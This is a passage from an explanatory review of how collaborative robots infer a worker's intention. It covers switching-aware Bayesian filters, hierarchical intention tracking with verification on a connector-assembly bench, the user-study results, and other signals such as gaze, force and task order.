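With the same 100 updates in favour of A, the belief in A now levels off at about 99%. When the worker turns to B, the prediction step first lowers it to 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.0%. The new reading is twice as probable under B, so the belief in A becomes 0.980 ÷ (0.980 + 2 × 0.020), or about 96%. Over the next five updates it falls to 91%, 82%, 68%, 52% and 35%, so B becomes the more probable goal at the sixth update, a fifth of a second after the change.

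Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, show why the belief levels off. They write the two-goal filter in terms of L, the logarithm of the odds for A, and H, the chance of a change, which equals 1 − κ. The prediction step replaces L with:

L + log[(1 − H)/H + e⁻ᴸ] − log[(1 − H)/H + eᴸ]

When the odds are nearly even, L is near zero and this is roughly (1 − 2H)·L, so a small part of the old evidence is lost at each update. When L is large, the result approaches but never exceeds log[(1 − H)/H], which for κ = 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. The filter starts each new reading with odds no more extreme than that, however long the worker has been heading for A. At H = 0, no evidence is lost and the odds have no upper limit, as in the fixed-goal filter.

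Jain and Argall's tests show the same failure with people at the controls. Twelve novices steered an arm towards objects, and in some trials they changed goal partway. One method used the whole path so far and assumed a single goal. After a change, it often assigned a high probability to the wrong goal, and its score on a measure that penalises confident mistakes was significantly worse than that of the filter that allowed for switching. In trials without a change, the fixed-goal method was correct slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. Allowing for switching probably reduces accuracy slightly when the goal stays the same.

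A robot can also stop old evidence from piling up by starting its estimate afresh at each new task. Liu and colleagues did this in an on-screen experiment, where people clicked on a task and a cartoon figure travelled to it, so the program could detect when each task ended. On the connector bench, the end of a task is less clear because the worker may come back to a connector. The filter with κ does not depend on detecting when a task ends.

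*Long-term Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction using Mutable Intention Filter and Warp LSTM* (2020) describes a filter that holds many guesses about where a pedestrian is going, each tied to one possible goal, and whose estimate recovers if the pedestrian changes course. In 2022, Huang and colleagues used an adapted version to estimate which connector an assembly worker would choose. The new model included changes of intention as ordinary behavior, which their earlier work had treated as anomalies.

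### Choosing κ

The worked example comes out differently with other values of κ:

| κ | Belief in A levels off at | Updates needed to prefer B | Time at 30 updates a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 1 | 0.03 s |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2 | 0.07 s |
| 0.99 | 99% | 6 | 0.2 s |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 9 | 0.3 s |
| 0.999999 | 99.9999% | 19 | 0.6 s |
| 1 | No limit | 101 | 3.4 s |

If κ is too low, the filter discards past readings too quickly. At 0.5 with two goals, its estimate depends only on the latest reading. At 0.9, two bad readings in a row are enough to reverse the estimate. The problem is worse when the evidence is weak. If each reading favours A by only 1.1 to 1, a filter with κ = 0.99 still reaches about 91%, but one with κ = 0.9 levels off at about 61%, so a robot that waited for 80% before acting would never act.

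If κ is too high, the robot is slow to follow a change, but the delay grows gradually. In this example, raising κ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds three updates, or a tenth of a second. Most of the benefit comes from allowing any change at all, so a designer who is unsure can reasonably choose a value on the high side. With weaker evidence, though, each extra nine in κ adds a longer delay.

The right value of κ also depends on how often the program updates. At 30 updates a second, κ = 0.99 implies that an intention lasts 3.3 seconds on average. At 5 updates a second, it implies 20 seconds. Jain and Argall used the equivalent of κ = 0.9 and left the question of how to choose this value for later work.

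People seem to adjust their own κ to the situation. Glaze and colleagues asked participants which of two sources had produced each dot on a screen, and varied how often the source switched. The switching rates that best explained the participants' answers rose and fell with the true rates, though imperfectly. The connector robot, however, uses the same κ whether a worker is settling into a routine or looking for a fault.

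### When the assumptions fail

The filter needs the location of each goal. The fixed regions on the connector bench work only while nobody moves the parts. If a tray slides 20 cm along the bench, the likelihoods are wrong even if the wrist tracking is perfect. The probabilities of the listed goals must also add up to 1, so a hand heading somewhere not on the list still raises the probability of whichever listed goal fits best.

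Both likelihood models, as described here, rely on the worker reaching fairly directly for the goal. A worker who has to reach around the robot's arm will often start in the wrong direction. A lower β or a wider bell curve makes the estimate less sensitive to such detours, but direct reaches then also provide less information about the goal.

Equal chances of switching are unrealistic on the connector bench. With four connectors, the preparation area and κ = 0.99, the model gives a worker at connector 2 a 0.25% chance per update of switching to each of the other four places. But a worker who has just aligned one connector usually goes back to the preparation area for the next half. With a matrix that reflected this, the robot would recognise the usual next move sooner. In 2022, Huang and colleagues suggested learning the order of the task from recordings, but the 2025 version still uses equal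 chances. A constant κ also makes an intention that began a moment ago as likely to end as one that has lasted ten seconds, although aligning a tight connector always takes some time.

The most easily overlooked assumption is that errors in successive frames are independent. The program multiplies the likelihoods as if each frame were new evidence, but a hand that curves around an obstacle may point the wrong way for ten frames in a row. If each of those frames favors the wrong goal by 2 to 1, a fixed-goal filter reaches odds of 1,024 to 1 for that goal because of a single detour. With κ = 0.99, the belief in the wrong goal still climbs to about 99%, but six frames in the right direction reverse it. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that one version of their likelihood made the prediction errors unrealistically small, so the belief reacted too strongly to each reading, and they loosened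 the model to steady it.

Even a well-chosen κ can't help when the worker's actions fit several goals equally well. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) adapted Jain and Argall's filter to a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, using each step the cook took as evidence. The filter identified the right recipe about as early as the researchers' own method when the cook kept to one recipe, but it was slower after a switch. In a single run with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and the filter did not identify the parfait until the last step. The two recipes share ingredients, so much of the cook's activity fit both. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes such methods as generally passive because they infer a person's intent only after the person has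 acted.

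## How can a robot follow several levels of intention at once?

On the connector bench, a worker who wants to guide the arm reaches for its gripper. A filter with a single list of goals could handle this wish for contact by adding the gripper as another possible destination for the hand, but it would then treat every change of goal alike. If the hand turns from connector 2 to connector 3, the robot only has to change which part it presses next, whereas if the hand turns to the gripper, the arm has to stop avoiding the worker and start approaching.

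Hierarchical intention tracking separates these two kinds of change by arranging intentions in a tree. Huang and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 and rebuilt it in 2025, adding a check that lets the arm back out if the system has detected cooperation by mistake.

### The intention tree

In an *intention tree*, every intention at a lower level belongs to exactly one intention at the level above, its parent. On the connector bench, the upper-level intentions are coexistence and cooperation. Coexistence has five children: the four connectors and the preparation area. Cooperation has one child, the repair of a failure, whose location is a region around the gripper that moves with the arm. The method allows any number of levels, though the trees on the bench have only two.

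The tree changes the probabilities the program assigns to a worker's goals. Each level has its own persistence probability κ, and a lower-level intention can switch only to another child of the same parent, so moving to the other branch requires a change at the upper level. With κ = 0.99, a worker at connector 2 has a 0.2% chance of turning to the gripper at the next update if the six goals form a flat list, but a 1% chance in the tree, because cooperation is the only alternative to coexistence. A flat list would also start each goal at one chance in six, while the tree starts the gripper at 50% and each of the other five places at 10%.

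Even when the program calculates that the worker almost certainly wants contact, it also uses the tree to estimate which connector the worker would be heading for if they didn't. If the robot has to abandon an approach, it already has an estimate of where the worker is going.

### One pass up and down

Each new wrist position triggers one pass through the tree. In the steps below, ℓ is a likelihood, p a prediction and b a belief.

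1. **Score the places.** The program calculates ℓ(g), the likelihood of the new position for each place g, with the bell-curve model of movement.
2. **Predict within each branch.** It applies κ among the children of each parent, which gives p(g | parent).
3. **Propagate likelihoods upward.** The likelihood of a parent is the average of its children's likelihoods, weighted by the predictions: ℓ(parent) = Σ ℓ(g) · p(g | parent).
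4. **Update.** Bayes' rule gives a new belief within each branch, b(g | parent), and a new belief over the parents, b(parent).
5. **Propagate posteriors downward.** The overall belief in a place is b(g) = b(g | parent) · b(parent).

For example, a worker who has been busy at connector 2 starts to reach for the gripper. The robot's belief is 0.90 for coexistence and 0.10 for cooperation. Within the coexistence branch, connector 2 has 0.80 and the other four places have 0.05 each. The new reading has a relative likelihood of 6 for the gripper, 2 for connector 2 and 1 for each of the others. These numbers are invented, except κ, which is 0.99 at both levels, as in the 2025 system.

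| Place | Belief within its branch | After prediction | Likelihood | After update | Overall belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector 2 | 0.80 | 0.793 | 2 | 0.884 | 0.629 |
| Each of the other four places | 0.05 | 0.052 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Gripper | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.288 |

In the upward pass, coexistence gets a likelihood of 2 × 0.793 + 4 × 1 × 0.052, or about 1.79. Cooperation has only one child, so it gets that child's likelihood of 6. The prediction step at the upper level changes the beliefs in coexistence and cooperation from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.892 and 0.108. Multiplying these by the likelihoods and rescaling gives 0.71 for coexistence and 0.29 for cooperation, and the last column of the table follows from these values. Three more similar readings raise the belief in cooperation to 57%, 80% and 92% in turn.

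Because the upward step takes an average, doubt about the part affects the estimate of whether the worker wants contact. If the worker were equally likely to be at any of the five places, each would have a weight of 0.2 and coexistence would get a likelihood of only 1.2. The same reading would then favour cooperation by 5 to 1 instead of 3.3 to 1. Huang and colleagues made the related observation in 2022 that a short delay at the lower level is critical to accuracy at the upper one.

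The 2022 version ran the two levels at different rates. A filter adapted from *Long-term Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction using Mutable Intention Filter and Warp LSTM* tracked the places 30 times a second. The filter replaces guesses that predicted the latest movement badly with copies of those that predicted it well. A few guesses (1% per round in the pedestrian version) then switch to another goal at random, which serves the same purpose as κ. The upper level ran five times a second. The researchers wanted it to be less sensitive because an arm that jumped between avoiding and approaching would be unstable. They also expected people to change how they interact with the robot less often than they change parts.

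In 2025, Huang and colleagues ran both levels 30 times a second with the same κ. For a trial of 167 seconds, the average length with their full system, this setting implies about 50 changes between coexistence and cooperation. That is far more than the workers made, since they needed the arm fewer than two times per trial, or about four changes. The belief in cooperation also drifts back towards 50% when the readings carry little information, as they do while the hand is moving fast, and it covers half the distance in about 1.1 seconds. Stable behaviour therefore has to come from the rules that turn the belief into movement.

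### From belief to movement

The 2025 system acts only when a probability has stayed past a threshold for a set time.

| What the robot concludes | Condition | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The worker is aligning a part | One connector stays above 0.8 for 2 s | Adds the connector to its queue |
| The alignment is finished | The connector falls below 0.25 | Treats the part as ready to press |
| The worker wants contact | Cooperation stays above 0.9 for 0.5 s | Moves towards the wrist |
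| The worker does not want contact after all | The fixed places stay above 0.8 for 1 s | Goes back to avoiding the worker |
| The worker has taken hold | Contact force exceeds 20 N | Lets the worker guide it |
| The worker has let go | Force stays below 3 N for 1.5 s | Presses at that spot |

In coexistence mode, the arm presses the connectors in the order the worker aligned them. Because of the two-second wait (1.5 seconds in 2022), a hand that only passes over connector 4 does not add it to the queue. Each connector can enter the queue only once, and the arm presses it only once. If a push fails and the worker realigns the part, the belief shifts back to that connector with the hand, but the arm will not press it again unless the worker leads the arm there.

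An *artificial potential field* steers the arm between these tasks. The program treats the target as attracting the gripper and the worker's wrist as repelling it, and adds them to get a direction. Sometimes the two effects cancel out, and the arm gets stuck between its target and a hand that is still adjusting the part. The system tracks only the right wrist, so the field doesn't keep the arm away from the worker's left hand or head.

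In cooperation mode, the worker's wrist attracts the gripper instead. Once the contact force passes 20 N, roughly the weight of 2 kg, the robot switches to *admittance control*, which lets the arm move in response to a push. Intention tracking pauses while the worker is holding the arm.

The switch between modes is briefly awkward, because the arm avoids hands until it has evidence that someone wants contact. In a 2022 demonstration, a worker noticed a failed joint, realigned it and reached for the gripper, which moved away. The arm turned round and came to the hand only after the program had identified the wish for contact. In *Seamless Interaction Design with Coexistence and Cooperation Modes for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2022) presented this as a more natural way of changing modes than the one in the car-assembly system that inspired their task, where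 the worker presses a button or pushes on the arm.

### Backing out of a mistaken approach

A hand near the gripper may have other business there. The 2025 paper illustrates three cases:

- A worker heading for the upper-left connector passes close to the gripper, and the robot takes this for a request.
- A worker believes that a push has failed, reaches for the arm, then sees that the joint is fine and withdraws.
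- A worker reaches for the arm to repair a joint, but the part comes loose again and the worker goes back to it.

The robot misread only the passing worker's hand. The other two workers wanted the arm at first and then changed their minds. Huang and colleagues count all three cases as false cooperation detections, which is reasonable from a worker's point of view because each time an arm is approaching someone who does not want it.

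To catch these cases, the system switches to a second tree as soon as the arm starts to approach. The lower level keeps the same places. At the upper level, *normal* means the hand is still heading for the gripper, and *abnormal* means it is heading for a connector or the preparation area. If the value for *abnormal* stays above 0.8 for more than a second before the worker makes contact, the arm returns to its own work. For example, when the passing worker's hand kept moving away, the arm turned back and pressed the lower-left connector.

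Huang and colleagues call this a third level of intention, *verification*, but the calculation involves less than the name suggests. The second tree uses the same wrist positions, model of movement and κ as the first. In effect, the program checks again whether the hand is going to the gripper or somewhere else, with a different threshold and waiting time.

Asking again can still be worthwhile, because people react to an approaching arm. Someone who wants the arm to come closer will usually keep reaching, and someone who does not will pull away. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Towards Safe Multi-Level Human-Robot Interaction in Industrial Tasks* that a robot could clear up an ambiguous intention by asking aloud, or by acting in a way that makes people with different intentions react differently.

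The check gives the least protection to a worker who does not react, such as one concentrating on a tight joint with eyes on the part and hands still. With the published settings, if the same variance applies in all three dimensions, each reading of a nearly still wrist 10 cm from a connector and 30 cm from the gripper favours the connector by about 3.6 to 1. If the arm then comes within 5 cm of the wrist, each reading favours the gripper by about 1.2 to 1. The arm's movement alone has shifted the evidence towards the robot's mistaken estimate. At an assumed speed of 0.2 m/s, the arm would move 20 cm during the one-second wait, enough to bring it as close to the wrist as the connector is.

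The 2023 paper warned that noisy human behaviour could lead to wrong estimates and even to "dangerous actions". It described two simpler safeguards from the same laboratory. One pauses the arm when a camera detects a person within the arm's range of motion, and the other pauses it after unexpected contact. Huang and colleagues considered both safeguards ready for industry, but described hierarchical intention tracking as still under development.

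### The 2022 pilot

The first results come from a pilot study in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking* (2022), in which five people did ten trials on each of three systems. One baseline had only coexistence mode, so the arm followed the order of the parts but could not help repair a failure. The other had only cooperation mode, so the worker had to lead the arm by hand to every connector and make every push with it. The researchers chose these baselines because robots with only one of the two modes are common in industry.

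| System | Completion time (s) | Path the arm took by itself (m) | Path under guidance (m) | Average human force (N) | Human energy (J) | Failed connectors per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence only | 104.2 ± 17.6 | 3.80 ± 0.65 | – | – | – | 1.2 |
| Cooperation only | 35.2 ± 3.4 | – | 2.36 ± 0.17 | 5.51 ± 0.39 | 21.04 ± 2.52 | 0 |
| Intention tracking | 97.2 ± 15.5 | 3.40 ± 0.51 | 0.65 ± 0.37 | 0.48 ± 0.24 | 5.71 ± 3.30 | 0 |

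Intention tracking left no failed connectors. It needed about a quarter of the energy that constant guidance did but took nearly three times as long, which was still slightly faster than the coexistence baseline. People using that baseline could not repair a failed push, so they tried to prevent failures by readjusting the aligned parts, on average 4.6 times per trial. An average of 1.2 connectors still failed.

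The researchers warned that the time for constant guidance is not a fair comparison. For safety, they limited the arm to a low speed when it moved by itself near a person, but a person guiding it could move it faster. They expected effective speed and separation monitoring to bring their method's time down to match constant guidance, but left building such a system for later work.

### The 2025 study

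The later study had ten participants, five women and five men, with an average age of about 30. Each used four systems six times: the two baselines, intention tracking without the verification tree, and the full system. Before starting, they had time to get used to how the arm avoided people, approached them and yielded to guidance. In a survey before the experiment, they reported more trust in a robot to do simple tasks than willingness to work with one, and they had lower expectations of its ability to recognise their intentions. Huang and colleagues dropped four trials in which participants departed from the procedure.

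| Average per trial | Coexistence only | Cooperation only | Tracking without verification | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trials | 60 | 60 | 59 | 57 |
| Completion time (s) | 103.1 ± 8.5 | 64.5 ± 11.7 | 171.1 ± 45.4 | 167.1 ± 33.5 |
| Robot's path (m) | 2.96 ± 0.22 | 1.79 ± 0.19 | 5.54 ± 1.82 | 5.15 ± 1.13 |
| Human path (m) | 6.72 ± 1.86 | 8.90 ± 3.23 | 12.50 ± 4.88 | 12.55 ± 4.36 |
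| Human force (N) | – | 9.42 ± 1.44 | 1.33 ± 0.69 | 1.03 ± 0.59 |
| Human energy (J) | – | 31.8 ± 7.5 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 8.9 ± 7.2 |
| Failures left unrepaired | 1.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures repaired with guidance | – | – | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.74 ± 0.13 |
| False cooperation detections | – | – | 0.58 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but those for the times, paths, forces and energies are more likely standard deviations. A standard error of 45 seconds over 59 trials would imply a standard deviation of about 350 seconds, twice the average time.

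The full system repaired every failure and cut the energy people spent on the arm by 72% compared with constant guidance. However, it took 2.6 times as long as constant guidance, and this time it was also slower than the coexistence baseline. That baseline finished early because it made one push per part and did not repair failures, leaving 1.84 of the four connectors faulty. Per good connector, the full system took about 42 seconds, slightly less than the coexistence baseline's 48 but far more than the 16 seconds of constant guidance, in which a person leads the arm by hand.

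The robot ran at 30% of its maximum speed to protect the participants, as it had in 2022, and this accounts for some of the gap. A faster arm would probably not close it, because the arm travelled nearly three times as far with the full system as under constant guidance. It had to find its own way around the worker and repeat the failed pushes, and some of its approaches were mistaken. The waiting times in the thresholds account for little of the gap. Four waits of two seconds, plus the waits before and after each repair, come to about 12 seconds per trial, and the worker is aligning parts during some of that time anyway.

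The energy saving is real but small in absolute terms. The 31.8 J that people spent under constant guidance is about the work of lifting a one-kilogram bag three metres. This figure counts only the work they did on the robot's arm, and the recorded human path was about 40% longer with the full system. For connectors this size, an employer would hardly accept another 103 seconds per set to save 23 J. The full system would be easier to justify for a job with much stiffer parts, repeated all day, because each push by hand would strain the worker more. Huang and colleagues point to this risk of injury, but they measured force and energy in short trials, not strain over a working day.

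### How often the arm came uninvited

With verification, the system averaged 0.86 false cooperation detections per trial, or about 49 over 57 trials. That is one for every three and a quarter minutes of work. In the same trials, people repaired about 99 failures with the arm's help. If each repair began with one correct detection, about a third of the arm's approaches were unwanted. Without verification, there were about 34 false detections and 95 repairs, so on the same assumption about a quarter of the approaches were unwanted.

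The same tree triggers the approach in both systems, so the higher rate does not mean that verification causes false detections. Chance may explain the difference, or people may have moved more freely near an arm they expected to back off. An arm that turns back early also returns sooner to the shared space, where it can make the same mistake again.

Verification helped in trials with at least one false detection. People used an average of 9.3 J of energy and took 178 seconds in the 33 such trials with the full system, compared with 20.5 J and 202 seconds in the 21 without verification. Much of the extra energy presumably went into pushing away an arm that kept moving toward them. Over all the trials, the full system was four seconds faster, which is too small a difference to mean anything, but the reduction in energy is probably not due to chance.

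Huang and colleagues did not report how many of the 49 approaches ended before the arm reached the person, which is the most important number for safety. One participant recalled no false detection with the full system that required them to act. Another said it was unsafe when the robot, in the version without verification, came closer while they did not intend to cooperate.

### What the participants thought

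Participants rated each system from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Coexistence only | Cooperation only | Tracking without verification | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Trust | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Adaptability | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Efficiency | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Mental fatigue (lower is better) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
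| Physical fatigue (lower is better) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Recognised which part they meant | 3.9 | – | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Recognised whether they wanted contact | – | – | 3.7 | 4.7 |

People felt less safe with the full system than with either baseline. With ten participants, the gap of 0.4 from the coexistence baseline was not statistically significant, and the gap of 0.6 from constant guidance is probably not significant either. Without verification, people felt even less safe, and the difference from constant guidance was significant. One participant said of constant guidance, "I felt relatively safe because the robot wasn't moving on its own." Another felt unsafe with an arm that was trying both to avoid them and to cooperate in case they wanted it to. These comments suggest that predictability affected how safe people felt. A robot that switches between behaviours depending on a hidden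 estimate is harder to predict, even when the estimate is right, than one that always keeps away or only moves when someone pushes it.

The efficiency ratings were almost the reverse of what the time taken would suggest. Constant guidance was the fastest system and scored 2.0, while the full system took more than two and a half times as long and scored 2.7. Participants may have been judging how much of the work the robot took off them, or how little of their own time they spent attending to it. Both would matter in a workplace, but they are different from output per hour.

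Verification most clearly improved people's ratings of how well the robot understood whether they wanted contact, which rose from 3.7 to 4.7. It also significantly reduced physical fatigue. Other results are weaker than the paper suggests. For example, it reports significantly higher satisfaction than with constant guidance, but the p-value is 0.051, just over the usual limit of 0.05, and the study made many such comparisons.

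The order of the systems may also have influenced the ratings. Half the participants used one tracking system first and half used the other first, but one comment refers to the two baselines as the "previous two", which suggests that the baselines came before both. If so, people would have had a dozen trials of practice with the task before they used the tracking systems, and would also have been more tired.

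### Accuracy in a single trial

In 2022, Huang and colleagues reported that the intention the program rated most likely was correct in 90.4% of camera frames at the lower level and 94.5% at the upper level. In 2025 the figures were 90.0% for the part, 87.8% for the choice between coexistence and cooperation, and 95.5% for verification. Each set of figures comes from one trial that the researchers chose to illustrate the method. On the project's web page, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2023) give the 2022 figures without mentioning this, and also state that the system guarantees "100% task success".

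One trial cannot show how accuracy varies between people, and the share of correct frames is a poor guide to how the robot behaves. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 12.2% over a trial of average length adds up to about 20 seconds. Those errors would be harmless if they were spread over hundreds of brief flickers, because the waiting times filter those out, but a few long stretches of error could cause several unwanted approaches. Cooperation also takes up only a small part of a trial, so a program that always output "coexistence" would be right in most frames and useless for repairs. The count of false detections over 57 trials is much better evidence than any of these percentages.

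### A better balance?

Huang and colleagues conclude that their system balances efficiency, physical workload and comfort while ensuring safety and completing the task. Their results support the claims about workload and completion, since people finished every set of connectors with little force and reported hardly more physical fatigue than with an arm they never had to touch. The evidence on comfort is mixed, because people were more satisfied but felt less safe. The efficiency claim holds only against a baseline that leaves nearly half its connectors faulty. The researchers tested a slow arm under supervision and measured how safe people felt, so the study does not show that the arm would be safe at working speed.

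It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from inferring intentions. Both baselines lack one of the two modes, so the full system would compare well with them however it switched between modes. A fairer comparison would be a system with the same two modes and a pedal for calling the arm, which the worker would need to press fewer than two times per trial. Neither study included such a system, or one that tracked all six goals in a flat list. The 2025 study isolated only the verification component, so its results show that a robot which infers a wish for contact should be able to change its response, but not that inferring the wish is better than letting the worker signal it.

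## What other signals reveal intention, and what do trained neural networks gain from them?

The connector robot estimates intention only from the position of one wrist. It cannot do this until the hand moves, and it cannot distinguish two intentions while they produce the same movement. Other signals can help, because workers often look at a target before their hand reaches it, and the steps they have already finished limit what can come next. But every extra signal needs a sensor, and many of these sensors work badly in ordinary factory conditions.

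### Where the worker is looking

People tend to look at the target of an action before their hand reaches it. Eye-tracking glasses can measure gaze, and software can estimate it from a camera image. *GEAR* (2025) describes an assembly system in which the robot brings whichever part the worker looks at, without any other command.

Many glances have nothing to do with the next action, though. A worker may be checking a joint, looking for a tool or watching the robot. Poor light, reflections from metal and anything in front of the face also spoil camera estimates of gaze, and eye-tracking glasses sit where safety glasses need to go.

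In *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared gaze with other signals. Five people reached for the parts of a gear assembly while a depth camera filmed them and a sensor on the hand recorded its movement. A neural network then chose among six possible intentions.

| Signals | Correct |
|---|---|
| Positions of the parts | 38% |
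| Gaze | 43% |
| Hand sensor | 73% |
| Body joints | 76% |
| Body joints and hand sensor | 79% |
| Body joints, hand sensor and gaze | 82% |
| All four | 92% |

Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Gaze did better, but it added only three points to the two movement signals. The positions of the parts were the weakest signal alone, yet they added ten points to the other three. A weak signal can help a lot if it is wrong on different occasions from the others. The gain could also come from how the trials were recorded. Participants ended each trial by picking up the part, and if the recordings include that moment, the part's own movement reveals which one they chose.

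The hand sensor works even when an arm or a body blocks the camera. Noise in the camera data reduced the system's accuracy by about 8%, and noise in the hand sensor data reduced it by about 3%. The network estimates how reliable each signal currently is, for example by checking whether the distances between the worker's joints are plausible, and weights the signals accordingly. Removing parts of this weighting increased these losses in accuracy.

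Head direction is easier to measure than gaze, because the head fills more of the image and a camera can detect it even from behind. *Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration* (Hernandez-Cruz, Zhang and Youcef-Toumi, 2024) combined head direction with the orientation and velocity of the hand. The targets were a cereal box, a banana and a milk jug, about 30 cm apart. The combination was correct 90% of the time, compared with 48% for hand orientation alone, 43% for head direction and 31% for hand velocity.

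The result for head direction is even weaker than it looks, because a program that named the same object every time would get exactly the precision (18.88%) and F1 score (26.32%) that the researchers report. Precision is the share of a program's answers that are right, and the F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of true cases the program finds. With objects this close together, people may move their eyes and hardly turn their heads.

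### Combining gaze and hand motion

The eyes arrive early, but they also leave early, often moving to the next target while the hand is still busy with the present one. Trombetta, Rotithor and colleagues (2020), in *Human Intention Estimation using Fusion of Pupil and Hand Motion*, deal with this by shifting the weight from gaze to hand over time. For each goal, their program calculates:

fused probability = w · (probability from gaze) + (1 − w) · (probability from hand), with w = α · e^(−βT)

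T is the time since the most probable goal last changed. The designer chooses α, the weight of gaze just after a change, and β, the speed at which that weight fades. The gaze probability depends on how close the worker's gaze point is to the object. The hand probability comes from a filter that, like the one on the connector bench, allows for changes of goal. The filter uses the fused result as the starting belief for its next update.

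Trombetta and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 1. If T is in seconds, gaze has a weight of 60% just after a change, 22% after one second and 8% after two seconds.

Suppose a worker means to put a screwdriver on block A, and block B is the only alternative. At first the worker looks at A but the hand has barely moved, so the probability of A is 0.9 based on gaze and 0.3 based on the hand. With gaze weighted at 60%, the fused value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, which already favours A. Two seconds later, the hand is close to A but the worker is looking at B, so the probability of A is 0.1 based on gaze and 0.8 based on the hand. The weight of gaze has now fallen to 8%, so the fused value is 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74. If the weight had stayed at 60%, the fused value would have dropped to 0.38 and the robot would have switched to B too soon.

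In a demonstration with six objects, the program picked out the screwdriver before the hand was near it. It also identified where the screwdriver would go 35 frames before it got there (more than a second at 30 frames a second). On the way it made two wrong guesses, when the person's gaze passed over other objects. The design makes such errors slightly worse, because every switch, right or wrong, resets T to zero and gives gaze its full weight again. One demonstration can't show how often such errors occur.

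### Force, speech, muscles and the brain

Contact force can be measured only once the person is touching the robot or a shared object, so it can confirm an approach, as it does on the connector bench, but can't warn of one.

Force is less useful for predicting what happens next. In *Estimating Human Intent for Physical Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, Townsend, Mielke and colleagues (2017) had 20 pairs of people carry a long board, and measured its motion and the force at one person's handles 200 times a second. The researchers expected to use both, but their neural network predicted better without the force data. The force readings were noisy, and each pair developed its own way of communicating through the board. From 0.75 seconds of past motion, the network predicted velocity over the next 0.25 seconds with a typical error of about 0.14 m/s. The researchers still thought force might help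 detect the start of a movement.

Workers can say what they intend to do before they start moving. A microphone doesn't need a clear view of the worker, but machine noise and hearing protection make spoken communication harder. Like a pedal, speech suits occasional requests better than constant use.

Without a camera, electrodes on the skin can detect the electrical activity of muscles, which begins slightly before the limb moves, and a headset can record brain activity. Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, note that noise makes muscle sensors less effective in practice. They suggest using a brain-signal headset to help judge a worker's emotional state, but they tested their decision method only in simulation. At an ordinary assembly bench, a few hundredths of a second of extra warning would hardly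 justify attaching sensors to the worker.

### What the finished steps rule out

If a worker has to join parts a and b in either order, then add c, and may finish with d, only four sequences are possible. Without the rules about order, there would be 30. Hawkins, Bansal and colleagues, in *Modeling structured activity to support human-robot collaboration*, write such rules as a tree of required actions and alternatives the worker can choose between. Their program converts the tree into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. The unknowns in the network are whether each action happens and, if so, when it starts and ends. Evidence for one action changes the probabilities of all the others on the same branch.

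In their test, a person built one of two toys, and the robot had to bring the right bins of parts. Both toys started from the same base, so at first the robot usually brought the next bin for each toy. A single reach into one of these bins showed which toy the person was building, and therefore which two bins would come next.

This makes a single observation very informative, but it also makes a single error serious. The bins were about 15 cm apart. In simulation, the researchers shifted the apparent position of each reach by a random error with a standard deviation of 20 cm. A program set to treat the sensor as more accurate than it was sometimes brought two wrong bins in a row, while one that gave the sensor less weight brought bins for both toys. In trials with a real person, with only three trials per condition, the median total wait was 7.9 seconds when the sensor was accurate and the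 program was set to treat it as accurate, and between 13.6 and 19.6 seconds in the other three conditions.

In *Predictive intention recognition using deep learning for collaborative assembly*, Rekik, Gajjar and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to assembling a housing for a small computer board and its fan. The worker may begin with the top half or the bottom half, and the robot should start on the other one. The bin the worker reaches for first shows which half they are starting with.

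A second camera detected when a part had left its bin, but this evidence came late, so it was better for confirming what had happened than for predicting a reach. In one example, the program took 0.30 seconds to predict from the hand's path that the worker wanted the fan. The hand reached the fan at 0.86 seconds, and the part detector did not register the fan as missing until 2.20 seconds.

Rules about order help only if the robot can work out which step the worker has reached. This is hard because the robot may recognise from camera images that someone is inserting a screw, but not which screw it is. *Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2026) compares several ways of tracking the step. One is a hidden Markov model, a filter like the one on the connector bench, but with steps in place of goals. Another is an LSTM,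 a neural network trained on recordings of the same task. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Gear train, mostly fixed order | IKEA furniture, more varied order |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57% | 21% |
| Hidden Markov model | 50% | 40% |
| Simple rules with typical step durations | 46% | 46% |

The LSTM had learned the usual sequence, which helped only while people kept to it. It also had fewer than half as many training recordings for each piece of furniture as for the gear train. Poor action recognition doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers supplied the correct action at every moment, the LSTM still scored only 32% on the furniture, while an even simpler set of rules scored 82%.

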